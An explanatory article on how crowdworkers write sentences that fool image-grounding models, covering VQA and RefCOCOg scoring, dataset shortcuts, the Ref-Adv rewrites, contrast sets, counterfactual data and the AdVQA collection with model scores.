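# Human-written sentences that fool language-grounding models: crowdworkers as a source of hard test cases

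## What language-grounding models do and what it means to fool them

A language-grounding model connects words to something outside the text, usually the contents of an image. It may answer a question about a photograph, write a caption, or find the object that a phrase describes. Researchers test such a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of images and sentences with known answers, and report the share it gets right. From about 2016, studies showed that models with good benchmark scores could still fail in elementary ways. Some researchers responded by paying people to write fooling sentences, which are new sentences that a model gets wrong and other people get right. Crowdworkers write most of them. They are members of the public who do short tasks for small payments through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

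### Two tasks and their scoring rules

In visual question answering (VQA), the model receives an image and a free-form question such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" and returns a short answer. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Because people often disagree about what they see, each question was answered by ten workers who had not written it.

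The scoring rule makes room for that disagreement. If *n* of the ten people gave exactly the model's answer, the model's accuracy on the question is

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1).

An answer gets full credit if at least three people gave it, two thirds if two did and one third if one did. Suppose six people call a coat "white", three call it "tan" and one calls it "off-white". A model that answers "white" or "tan" scores 1, and a model that answers "off-white" scores 1/3. Answers must match exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation, articles and the spelling of numbers, so a correct synonym that nobody wrote scores zero. The rule is lenient on contested yes/no questions, since both answers get full credit if seven people say "yes" and three say "no". *StaR-KVQA* (2025), a paper on visual questions that require outside knowledge, still uses this formula.

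In referring expression comprehension, a model receives an image and a phrase that picks out one object, and it returns a bounding box, which is a rectangle around that object. In *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015) give the example "the man who is touching his head" and point out that "the man wearing blue" would have left the listener unsure which man was meant. Their dataset, now usually called RefCOCOg, holds 104,560 expressions for 54,822 objects. They chose only objects that shared the picture with one to three others of the same type, so that a phrase like "the dog" would not be enough to identify one. One worker wrote a description, and a different worker, given only the image and the description, clicked on the object. If the click missed, the researchers discarded the description and asked someone else.

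A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so predictions are scored by how much the two boxes overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a prediction counts as correct when this ratio exceeds 0.5. For example, if both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is 30 pixels too far to the right, they share 70 × 100 = 7,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,000 = 13,000. The ratio is about 0.54, so the prediction passes. With an error of 40 pixels, the ratio falls to 6,000 / 14,000, or about 0.43, and the prediction fails. A somewhat misplaced box can therefore pass, but a box around the wrong object rarely will, so the score mostly reflects whether the model chose the right object.

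### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on a dataset without the understanding the task is meant to test. The first VQA dataset had many. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes", without using the image or the rest of the question, was 87% accurate. These shortcuts arose partly because the question writers could see the image, so they rarely asked, for example, whether there was a clock tower in a street scene that didn't have one.

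Goyal and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by pairing images. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new people then answered the question for the chosen image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. Since the same question appears with two different answers, a program without access to the image must get at least one of them wrong.

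Balancing the data only partly fixed the problem. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions (few photographs show a banana that is not yellow, for example), and in about 9% of cases the ten new answers came out the same as the old one. A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on the original data. When trained and tested on the balanced data, it still scored 43.0%, compared with 59.1% for the best model in the comparison, which also received the image. A model could therefore reach nearly three quarters of the best 2016 score without the image.

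RefCOCOg also has shortcuts. In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) trained a model that never received the expression. It picked the right object from a list of ready-made boxes 41.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the full model and 20.4% for random choice. A rule meant to make the dataset hard partly explains this result. Every target appears with at least one other object of its type, so a model can rule out a lone bench or backpack without reading the expression.

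Cirik and colleagues also shuffled the words of every expression, which lowered the scores of the two models they tested by only 3 and 5 points. The experiment shows that these models gained little from word order on this dataset, but because they retrained the models on the shuffled text, it does not prove that the original models ignored word order. In a photograph of a pastry and a blue fork from *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (Akula, Gella and colleagues, 2020), models chose the same box whenever the phrase contained "pastry", however the other words were arranged.

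A model can get a high benchmark score by relying on a shortcut that works on most items. Akula and colleagues scrambled the words of the RefCOCOg test expressions and showed each expression to five people. A majority still picked the right object in 83.7% of cases. ViLBERT, the best model they tested, scored 83.6% with the words in their proper order. People given intact expressions, in samples of 100, scored between 95% and 98%, so ViLBERT was not at human level in 2020. But a system that ignored word order could in principle have matched ViLBERT's score, and most of the test items would not have revealed the difference. A later model that approached the human score would need to be sensitive to sentence structure on only a small share of the items. VQA v2 has a milder form of the same weakness wherever the question alone makes one answer much more likely than the others.

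Agrawal and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They told question writers that they had built a smart robot, and asked them to "stump" it with a question any human could answer from the picture. In pilot studies, this wording drew more interesting questions than asking people to stump a toddler or an alien. But the robot was fictional, so writers could not test a question on it and learn that "yes" would have been a safe guess. AdVQA, a dataset from 2021, had writers question a live model instead.

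### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers call many kinds of test "adversarial", and three of them are easy to confuse.

In computer vision the word usually refers to tiny changes in pixels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, wrote an algorithm that searches for a perturbation δ to an image *I* by minimising

*c* · loss(*I* + δ) + ‖δ‖².

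The loss term shrinks as the captioning model gets closer to a caption the attacker chose in advance, the squared term keeps the change to the image small, and the constant *c* balances the two. After a change too faint to see, the model gave a photograph of a stop sign a caption about a brown teddy bear on a bed. Since the picture looks the same to a person, nobody needs to check whether the original caption is still correct.

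Text is difficult to perturb automatically because every edit is visible and, as Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) observe in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, even a small one can greatly alter the meaning. Inserting "not", for example, flips the correct answer. Algorithms that edit text therefore tend to make changes that are unlikely to affect the correct answer, such as introducing a typing error, replacing "What has" with "What's", or adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage. More ambitious rewriting often makes the input invalid. When Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) ran a paraphrasing network on paragraph-long trivia questions in *Trick Me If You Can*, only 3% of its output was valid paraphrases.

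Fooling sentences are adversarial in yet another sense. A person writes a new sentence, or rewrites an old one, and may change its content as freely as its form. The writer can draw on knowledge of the world, describe an unusual relation between two objects, or use a figure of speech. The sentence need not look odd. Wallace and colleagues had trivia enthusiasts write questions to fool a computer system and found that human players answered them at least as accurately as ordinary questions. This method takes labour, since one person has to write each sentence and another has to check it.

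### When a fooling sentence is fair

In the standard definition, from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a writer looks for an example that the target model will misclassify but another person will not. So a fooling sentence is fair only if people other than the writer agree on the answer and the model gets it wrong.

A model's answer can differ from the writer's without being wrong. If a man in a photograph holds a cup and a phone, "What is he holding?" has two good answers, so a model can correctly say "cup" when the writer expected "phone". Writers also make mistakes. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, a text-only project described below, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of attempts, but the validated error rate, the share of all collected attempts on which other people confirmed that the model was wrong, was only 18.3%.

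Projects differ in how much agreement they require. Mao and colleagues accepted one correct click, while others ask for two or more matching judgments. VQA is a harder case because its scoring rule gives partial credit for partial agreement. If ten people give ten different answers to a question, no answer can score above 1/3, so a model's low score reflects the question more than the model. A set of hard questions therefore needs a human score beside the model's.

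### From "Beat the Machine" to Dynabench

Paying the public to find a model's errors predates the tests of language grounding. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described a game in which crowdworkers looked for web pages that a classifier would mislabel, such as hate speech it would label harmless. The researchers wanted to find "unknown unknowns", cases where the classifier was confident but wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five URLs they submitted and up to 50 cents for a URL that fooled the classifier.

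In the early versions, workers had to wait, sometimes for hours, to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, some workers submitted random web addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Others submitted easy finds that weren't needed, harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful. The researchers responded by splitting the task by type of error and paying larger bonuses when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. Separate, trusted judges still decided what counted as an error. After these changes, 27% of submissions in the hate-speech task exposed a mistake, compared with 9% of the pages that reviewers inspected in a conventional sample. The design already included much of later practice: a live model, a bonus for beating it, and independent people who decide whether the bonus is due.

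These workers searched for existing pages. People began writing the test cases themselves in "Build It Break It, The Language Edition", a contest that Ettinger, Rao and colleagues adapted from secure programming competitions and described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). Teams of "builders" made language systems, and teams of "breakers", who were researchers rather than crowdworkers, supplied pairs of nearly identical sentences. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. For example, "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" are both positive, but a crude system might read "mad" as a complaint. The small difference between the sentences was meant to make the cause of a failure identifiable. Breakers saw the systems' output on other sentences beforehand but could not test their own as they wrote.

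Dinan and colleagues gave the breaker's role to crowdworkers, who tried to write offensive messages that a detector would mark as safe. Workers saw the result at once and had two tries for each point. The researchers then retrained the detector on the successful messages and had workers attack it again. The points had no cash value, although most projects tie money to success. In *Challenge AI's Mind* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2018), a worker received five times the bonus if a sentence defeated a sentiment classifier and at least five other people validated it, and ten times if it also belonged to a category the developers had requested.

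Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, combined these elements on a large scale. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short passage. Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to every label. Writers had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then checked each apparent success, with a third to settle disagreements, and the writer's bonus depended on their verdict. Attenberg and colleagues had learned that paying people for fooling a model rewards bad labels as well as clever sentences, and the obvious defence is to withhold the bonus until others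 have checked the work.

Dynabench, launched by Facebook AI Research with several universities, turned this procedure into a public website. A visitor or paid worker types an example, the model responds within moments, and the page can show which words most influenced the prediction. The writer may explain why the example is correct and why the model might have failed. Other people verify the example, researchers train a stronger model on the collected examples, and a new round begins. Kiela and colleagues estimated that an Adversarial NLI example cost close to $1.00 on average, including validation, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for validated examples in two conventional datasets for the same task. They argued that the higher cost might be worthwhile if the tests stayed useful for longer, but this had not been established in 2021.

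Dynabench began with four text tasks in English: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. *Dynaboard* (2021) added a service for scoring uploaded models on the same data. The platform then expanded to images, and by the time of *Dynatask* (2022), which let outside groups set up their own tasks, it also had a leaderboard that included an adversarial visual question answering (VQA) dataset from Microsoft and Tsinghua University.

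## Rewritten descriptions that point to a different object

Writers can produce hard sentences without testing them on a model. To build the test set Ref-Adv, Akula and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers rewrite descriptions from RefCOCOg so that nearly the same words picked out a different object in the same photograph. Any model that relies on the words and ignores their arrangement should make mistakes on these descriptions.

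### How the workers made the set

The researchers first used their word-shuffling study to find the descriptions in which word order matters. They put a description in the easy split if most people had still matched it to the right object when its words were scrambled. The easy split holds 8,034 descriptions (83.7%), and the hard split holds the other 1,568. "A blue snowboard" and "The larger of two giraffes" are in the easy split. "A chair with a purse hanging from it" is in the hard one, presumably because the scrambled words could describe the purse as well as the chair.

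This filter is rough because people can often put a scrambled sentence back in order in their heads, so a description may end up in the easy split even though its word order carries information. Long sentences are harder to restore, and the hard descriptions are longer, at 10.2 words on average against 8.0. The filter therefore probably sorts partly by length.

Akula and colleagues did not consider the hard split a sufficient test because it came from the same collection as the training data. A model might do well on it by choosing the types of object that were often the target in training. To prevent this, they changed the targets to the wrong objects people had most often chosen when the words were scrambled. They asked three workers to describe each of these objects while keeping most of the content words of the original description. People's mistakes were evidence that those words could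 fit the new target if their order was ignored.

Three more workers then tried to find the object from each new description, and the researchers kept the 3,704 descriptions on which at least two succeeded. If each hard description supplied exactly one new target, workers wrote 4,704 rewrites and 79% passed.

Many of these sentences don't fool a model, since they didn't have to in order to be included. ViLBERT, the strongest model in the study, got about 1,080 of the 3,704 wrong. Hard cases make up a smaller share of this set than of one collected against a live model, but this set isn't fitted to one model's weaknesses.

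### One pair in detail

The hard split contains "The blue bike behind the red car", which a worker rewrote as "The red car behind the blue bike". The two phrases use the same words in a different order, but the first refers to the bike and the second to the car. A model that ignores word order receives the same input for both, with the same photograph, so it must return the same box. That box can be right for at most one of the phrases, so the model cannot score above 50% on a set of such pairs, however well it recognises bikes and cars.

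The argument needs both phrases to contain exactly the same words, and the workers only had to keep most of them. "A wooden boat carries 5 boys with skis" became "A pair of skis in the boat", which no longer mentions the boys. "A giraffe eating leaves off the tree" became "The giraffe that is not eating leaves off the tree", and a model could react to the added "not" without attending to order at all. (Winoground, a later dataset written by experts, made the words of each pair match exactly.)

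A model could also pass the bike-and-car pair without knowing what "behind" means, by choosing whatever the phrase describes first. This rule solves six of the eight example pairs in the paper's main illustration, including the chair and the purse, and fails only on the two that depend on negation. A good score on Ref-Adv (2020) would therefore be decent evidence that a model can tell which object a phrase is about, but weaker evidence that it understands spatial relations.

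### How models and people scored

Akula and colleagues trained four models on RefCOCOg, three of which have some linguistic structure built in. Compositional Modular Networks (CMN) splits a description into a subject, a relation and an object. MattNet loosens that template to handle more kinds of description. GroundNet follows the sentence structure supplied by a separate grammatical parser. ViLBERT has no built-in grammar, but it was first trained on a large collection of images and text. All four chose from a list of ready-made boxes. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

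| | Easy split | Hard split | Ref-Adv (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.11 | 54.47 | 42.90 |
| CMN | 69.55 | 68.63 | 49.50 |
| MattNet | 80.96 | 65.94 | 54.64 |
| ViLBERT | 85.93 | 72.00 | 70.90 |
| People | 98 | 95 | 96 |

To measure human accuracy, three workers looked at each of 100 descriptions per split, and a description counted as correct if at least two of them chose the right object. Using a majority vote raises human accuracy slightly, while each model had only one try. With samples this small, the differences between 95%, 96% and 98% could easily be chance. Neither the voting nor the sample size comes close to explaining the 25-point gap between people and ViLBERT on the rewritten descriptions.

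The models did not all struggle with the same test sets. ViLBERT lost 14 points between the easy and hard splits but only 1.1 more on the rewrites, a difference well within sampling error. CMN lost less than a point on the hard split but 19 on the rewrites. ViLBERT coped best with the rearranged sentences, even though it was the only one of the four models without built-in grammar. Akula and colleagues suggest that GroundNet did worst because its parser's analysis often failed to match the spatial relations in the picture.

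The scores also imply a minimum share of pairs in which a model gets both the original description and its rewrite right. If a model gets a share *p* of the originals right and a share *q* of the rewrites, that minimum is *p* + *q* − 1. For ViLBERT, it is 0.72 + 0.709 − 1, or about 43%. It is about 21% for MattNet and 18% for CMN. These figures are approximate because some originals have more rewrites than others. For GroundNet the sum is negative, so it may never have gotten both right. A model that ignores word order would never get both right when the two descriptions contain the same words but point to different objects. ViLBERT must therefore have used word order at least some of the time, unless small differences in wording were enough to identify the right object in a very large share of the pairs.

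### Two attempts at a repair

Akula and colleagues tried to make ViLBERT more sensitive to sentence structure in two ways. One was contrastive learning, which trains a model to prefer a correct match over incorrect ones. Let *i* be an image, *e* its description and *b* the correct box. The ordinary training loss ℓ(*i*, *e*, *b*) is the cross-entropy, which gets smaller as the model gives the correct box a higher probability. The contrastive method takes another example (*i*′, *e*′, *b*′) from the same training batch and makes two mismatches from it. The first puts the other description with the original image and box. The second puts the original description with the other image and box. The published formula is

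*L*(*i*, *e*, *b*) = F [ℓ(*i*, *e*, *b*) − ℓ(*i*, *e*′, *b*) − τ]₊ + F [ℓ(*i*, *e*, *b*) − ℓ(*i*′, *e*, *b*′) − τ]₊.

Here [*x*]₊ means max(0, *x*) and τ is a margin. F either sums the terms for all the other examples in the batch or keeps only the largest, which comes from the most confusing mismatch.

The minus sign before τ looks like a misprint. Suppose the correct match has a loss of 0.5, a mismatch has a loss of 0.6 and τ is 0.2. As printed, the bracket comes to −0.3, so the term is zero and the near tie has no effect on training. With the plus sign usual in losses of this kind, the bracket comes to 0.1, and training continues to adjust the model until the mismatch's loss is at least 0.2 higher than the correct match's.

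Adding up the terms raised ViLBERT's accuracy on Ref-Adv (2020) from 70.90% to 72.30%, and keeping only the largest raised it to 73.35%. But accuracy on the hard split, where word order matters just as much, fell by about 1.5 points in both cases. The drop is only 22 to 24 descriptions and may be noise. Still, if the model had become better at grammar, it should have improved on both sets. The choice of mismatches may explain this. The wrong description comes from a different photograph, so the model can reject it from the nouns alone, for example if it describes a dog on a sofa. The model would have learned more about word order by having to reject "the red car behind the blue bike" as a description of the bike.

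The researchers also reported that accuracy on the full test set fell from 83.63% to 83.00% when they added up the terms and to 82.70% when they kept the largest. They attributed this to the model no longer relying on biases that the training and test sets share. But the 82.70% figure is hard to reconcile with the same model's scores of 86.58% on the easy split and 70.46% on the hard one. Their weighted average is 83.9%, slightly above the original 83.63%.

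The other repair was to train ViLBERT on a second task at the same time. This task came from GQA, a dataset of questions about images. The researchers used only the questions whose answers depend on both sentence structure and spatial relations, such as "Is there a boy wearing a red hat standing next to yellow bus?" The two tasks shared several layers of the network but had separate output layers, and training alternated between them. Accuracy rose to 73.92% on Ref-Adv (2020), 73.79% on the hard split and 86.23% on the easy one. It also rose by 2.3 points on GQA.

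Joint training is the more convincing fix because it raised accuracy on every split. However, it requires a second labelled dataset, and the improvement was modest. ViLBERT got about 112 more of the 3,704 rewrites right and remained 22 points behind people.

### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Other researchers were making similar edits for other tasks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) make small edits to an existing test item, usually so that the correct answer changes. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so an expert judges what counts as a small edit. A model is consistent only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right.

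One of their ten contrast sets is for NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. For example, the researchers changed "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", or replaced one of the photographs. LXMERT, a model from the same period as ViLBERT, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the 994 edited items. It was consistent on 30.1% of the 479 sets. Consistency falls as sets get larger, and with about two edits per original, a model that made its errors at random at these rates would be consistent on roughly 28% of sets. LXMERT did barely better, so its success on one item was a poor guide to whether it would get the neighbouring items right.

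Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the ten datasets and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. All four datasets were text-only, so there is no human score to compare with the NLVR2 result. Ref-Adv (2020) offers a stronger human comparison.

Ref-Adv (2020) is a contrast set by this definition, as Akula and colleagues note. The two groups disagree about who should write the items. Gardner and colleagues recommend the people who built the dataset, because they know what it is supposed to test and may find that hard to explain to crowdworkers. For most datasets, each edit took these experts one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. The workers on Ref-Adv (2020) needed less explanation, since the shuffling study had already selected the sentences and the new targets. They had to describe a given object using mostly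 given words, and other people checked whether they had succeeded. Crowdworkers seem to be good enough for a task this narrow.

Both groups kept models out of the writing. Gardner and colleagues argue that watching a model's output while editing biases the writer towards that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a model's faults but can't prove it has none, because nobody can write every possible variation.

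Crowdworkers had already made edits of this kind for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), which used them for training as well as testing. Counterfactually augmented data combines original texts with versions that people have edited to reverse the label. Workers had to make negative film reviews positive, or positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers paid 65 cents per revision and spent $10,778 on the whole study, which also covered natural language inference.

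They trained a simple classifier based on word frequencies on 1,707 original reviews. It scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the revised reviews, and it scored 91.2% on revised reviews and 58.3% on originals. This second experiment serves as a control because it shows that the revised reviews weren't harder in themselves. Each classifier had learned patterns that did not carry over to the other set. Akula and colleagues used their rewrites only for testing, so their main results include no similar comparison.

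Training on both kinds of review gave 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. The revisions help because a worker who reverses the verdict on a horror film leaves the word "horror" in place. The word tends to occur in negative reviews, but it now appears under both labels and is no longer a useful clue. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, had less room to improve. Trained on originals alone, it scored 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on revised ones. Adding the revisions raised its score on revised reviews to 95.1%. Adding an equal number of original reviews instead would have raised that score only to 86.1%, though it helped slightly more on the original test.

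The same mechanism can backfire. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a mathematical model in which some features of a text determine its label and others merely accompany it. The ideal edit changes all the features that determine the label and nothing else. Workers who rely on simple patterns may change only one of several such features. The unchanged ones then appear under both labels, so a classifier learns to discount them. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues object that minimal edits are too simple, whether people or programs make them. They had a language model write looser revisions, which in some settings improved a sentiment classifier more than the hand-made ones did.

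### Word order, length or unfamiliar targets?

Akula and colleagues concluded from the falling scores that existing models fail to use linguistic structure. But besides changing the structure, the rewriting raised the average length again, to 11.4 words, and changed the target to an object that descriptions in the original dataset may seldom have referred to.

Length is probably a minor factor. CMN's score fell by less than a point between the easy and hard splits, where descriptions grow by 2.2 words. It fell by 19 points on the rewrites, which are only 1.2 words longer than the descriptions in the hard split. Longer descriptions are also not always harder. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with a different dataset of the same name, points out that a long description often contains more detail than a model needs, so matching part of it is enough.

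Unfamiliar targets are a more serious rival explanation for the drop in scores. Every RefCOCOg target appears alongside other objects of its type, so things that rarely appear in groups are seldom targets. Cirik and colleagues found that 43 of the 90 object categories in the underlying image collection were the target less than 1% of the times they occurred. A model trained on this data can learn that certain objects are almost never the answer. If it then chooses the chair when the phrase asks for the purse, it may have parsed the phrase correctly but been biased against choosing purses, or it may have ignored the word order. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The researchers deliberately chose new targets to counter such biases, so the drop combines both causes. ViLBERT was trained on a much wider range of images, which may be why the rewrites barely lowered its score.

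Results from later models also suggest that the errors come from habits picked up in training. *NAVER* (2025), which presents a system that reasons about descriptions with explicit logic, compares other models on RefCOCOg and Ref-Adv (2020). Florence2-L fell from 90.9% to 71.8% and SimVG from 88.9% to 74.4%, and both had RefCOCOg or its sister datasets in their training data. Four models without that training barely changed. The largest loss among them was 3.4 points, and GLIP-L rose from 54.6% to 55.7%. If the rewrites were simply harder to understand, these four models should have done much worse on them too.

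Another possible reason they didn't is that the photograph no longer has to contain other objects of the new target's type, so the target may be the only purse in the picture and easy to find by name. For a model without learned biases, that could offset the more difficult wording. The four models also scored only 33% to 61% on RefCOCOg to begin with, so other errors may hide the effect of word order.

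One result in the comparison is doubtful. *NAVER* reports that GroundingDINO-B, which had also trained on the RefCOCO datasets, fell only from 80.3% to 78.0%, but *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) gives 60.85% on Ref-Adv (2020) for a model of the same name. Among general-purpose vision-language models, *NePTune* reports 81.07% for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, and 76.13% for InternVL2.5-8B. These models had to draw their own boxes, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020. Researchers still use the set, and *VIRO* (2026) reports 64.2% for a system that turns each description into a small program.

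ViLBERT's 14-point loss on the hard split needs a different explanation, because those descriptions are originals with ordinary targets. The obvious explanation is word order, since people failed on the same items once the words were scrambled. But they may have failed partly because the photographs contain several objects that fit the words, and such photographs are harder for a model in any case. People lost only about 3 points on the intact descriptions, so the difficulty, whatever its source, affects models far more. Later models do make some use of word order, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 14.6 points when Dong and colleagues scrambled RefCOCOg descriptions.

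Testing a model on a plain phrase for the same new target would help to separate the causes of failure. If the model cannot find "the red car" in the photograph of the bike and the car, it has trouble with the target itself. If it can, but chooses the bike for "the red car behind the blue bike", the longer description is causing the error.

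## Crowdworkers questioning a live model in a single round

The workers who rewrote descriptions for Ref-Adv (2020) never saw a model's output. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) gave workers a live model to question and showed them its answer to every attempt. The resulting test set, AdVQA, contains 46,807 questions about photographs, each with ten human answers. All of them come from attacks on one model, which the researchers did not retrain along the way. (AVQA, released at the same time, used three rounds with retraining.)

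The crowdworkers tried to fool MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 VQA Challenge, a yearly contest on the VQA v2 benchmark. The model scored 73.58% on VQA v2 and people scored 80.78%, so by that standard measure it had little room to improve. One of its two components, MoViE, came from research on counting objects.

An earlier preprint by Sheng and colleagues describes a smaller version of the dataset, with 28,522 questions. Its scores differ from the final ones by several points, and the final paper's supplement still contains many of the old scores, so figures quoted elsewhere may not match those below.

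### From a typed question to a test item

Different workers wrote, checked and answered the questions. A writer on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph from COCO, the image collection behind VQA v2, typed a question and read the model's reply. The writer could use a magnifier to see small details. If the reply was wrong, the writer reported a success and the task ended. Otherwise the writer kept going for at least ten questions, but could skip the picture after three failures.

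According to the supplement to *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, the researchers admitted only writers in the United States with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Newcomers read eleven examples and then took a seven-question quiz on whether an answer was correct and whether a question was valid. Those who failed got an explanation and a second try. Writers received a bonus only after two other people confirmed that the question was valid and the model's answer was wrong.

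In the checking stage, two new workers saw the photograph, the question and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct and the question valid. A third worker settled any disagreement. A question was valid if the image was both necessary and sufficient for answering it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because nobody needs a picture to answer it. "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the picture shows nobody, or several people doing different things. Writers who earn a bonus are more tempted to write the second kind of invalid question, since almost any answer to a vague question can be called wrong.

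A strict reading of the rule would also exclude questions that require outside knowledge. The workers must have read it more loosely, because five of the 50 questions that the researchers examined from the finished set required outside knowledge.

Ten other workers then answered each question that passed. They could mark it "unanswerable", though the researchers told them to do so sparingly. The researchers mixed in control questions they had written, each with a single undisputed answer, and barred anyone who got three wrong.

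The researchers left out about 38% of the questions confirmed to have fooled the model. To balance the contributions of different writers, they randomly sampled two questions per photograph for the validation set (10,000 questions) and one per photograph for the test set (36,807).

### How often the workers succeeded

Writers made 208,932 attempts and reported success on 85,537 (40.94%). The checkers confirmed 75,571 of these successes, for a validated error rate of 36.17% across all attempts. They confirmed about 88% of the reported successes, compared with about 62% in the first round of Adversarial NLI. Wrong answers about a photograph are probably easier to agree on. People can count the cartoon drawings on a cat's tie, as one AdVQA question requires, but they often disagree about whether a statement follows from a passage.

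Sheng and colleagues compared their 36.17% with a validated error rate of 9.52% across all rounds of Adversarial NLI, and concluded that VQA models are much easier to fool. The comparison is a little unfair, because the lower figure includes later rounds against stronger models. The first round, at 18.3%, is a closer match, though still only about half the AdVQA rate. But the NLI writers also had a harder job, because they had to write to an assigned label, whereas the AdVQA writers could ask anything about the picture.

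Workers also fooled MoViE+MCAN less often than the final scores suggest. AdVQA is very hard because it contains only the questions that fooled the model. On ordinary VQA v2 questions, the model already lost about 26% of the available credit, partly because people disagree about the answers. Workers trying to fool it succeeded on 36% of attempts. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but they are fairly close, and the model answered most of the workers' questions acceptably.

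Writers took an average of 5.33 tries and 203 seconds to find a question that fooled the model, with medians of 4 tries and 107 seconds. The average number of tries is hard to reconcile with the totals, because 208,932 attempts for 75,571 confirmed successes is fewer than three attempts per success. The two figures may count attempts differently. At 203 seconds each, the confirmed questions took about 4,300 hours to write. Checking the reported successes required at least 171,000 further judgments, and the questions in the final set have 468,070 answers in total.

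### Scores of the 2021 models

The researchers trained various models on VQA v2 and tested them on both datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of them.

| | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 89.01 |
| M4C (reads text in images) | 67.66 | 36.57 |
| M4C, trained only on text-reading datasets | 32.89 | 33.84 |
| UniT | 64.34 | 32.12 |
| ViLBERT | 59.45 | 32.01 |
| VisualBERT | 70.40 | 31.96 |
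| Most common answer for each question type | – | 31.86 |
| BERT (question only) | 43.59 | 30.24 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| ResNet-152 (image only) | 26.66 | 20.59 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the model in the loop | 73.58 | 13.89 |

Apart from M4C and the model in the loop, every model that received both the image and the question scored between 27% and 33%, including VILLA, which its developers had trained to withstand automatic perturbations. A program with no access to the image scores about the same, 31.86%, by answering "no" to every yes/no question, "2" to every number question and "unanswerable" to everything else.

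A high score on VQA v2 did not predict a high score on AdVQA. UNITER-Large scored nine points higher than UniT on VQA v2 but two and a half points lower on AdVQA. Even the M4C model that had never trained on VQA v2 beat almost all the models that had on AdVQA. The researchers chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the AdVQA validation set, so these results may slightly overstate the models' performance.

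It may seem odd that the model in the loop scored 13.89% instead of zero, when every question had supposedly defeated it. The explanation is that two or three people decided whether its answer was wrong, and ten different people then supplied the answers used for scoring. One AdVQA question asks how many people can be seen in a room. Five of the ten workers answered 6, three answered 7, one said 5 and one said 8. If the model had said 7 and the checkers had counted 6, the question would have entered the dataset as a failure, and the scoring rule would still have given the model full credit. On the test questions where all ten people agreed, the model scored 0.18%. (A copy trained from a different random seed scored 30.02% on the whole test set.)

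People scored about eight points higher on AdVQA than on VQA v2, so the workers had not merely collected confusing questions. At least three people gave the same answer to 97.8% of the validation questions, compared with 93.4% on VQA v2. Sheng and colleagues suggest that writers asked more precise questions because they had to decide immediately whether the model had failed. The validity check must also have helped by removing questions with several good answers, but some doubtful questions remained. Always answering "unanswerable" scores 8.83% on questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical, so a fair number of workers could not answer questions that others had passed as valid.

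### Why a text-only model kept up

BERT received only the question, yet it scored higher than five of the twelve models that also received the image (not counting the model in the loop). Only the two versions of M4C beat it by two points or more. Even so, the scores by question type show that the images were of some use to these models.

| | Number | Other | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 35.55 | 8.83 | 65.87 |
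| BERT (question only) | 30.27 | 14.39 | 67.25 |
| VisualBERT | 37.06 | 21.23 | 56.77 |
| ViLBERT | 35.19 | 20.00 | 57.09 |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained | 34.53 | 19.26 | 50.42 |
| M4C | 38.01 | 21.62 | 64.66 |

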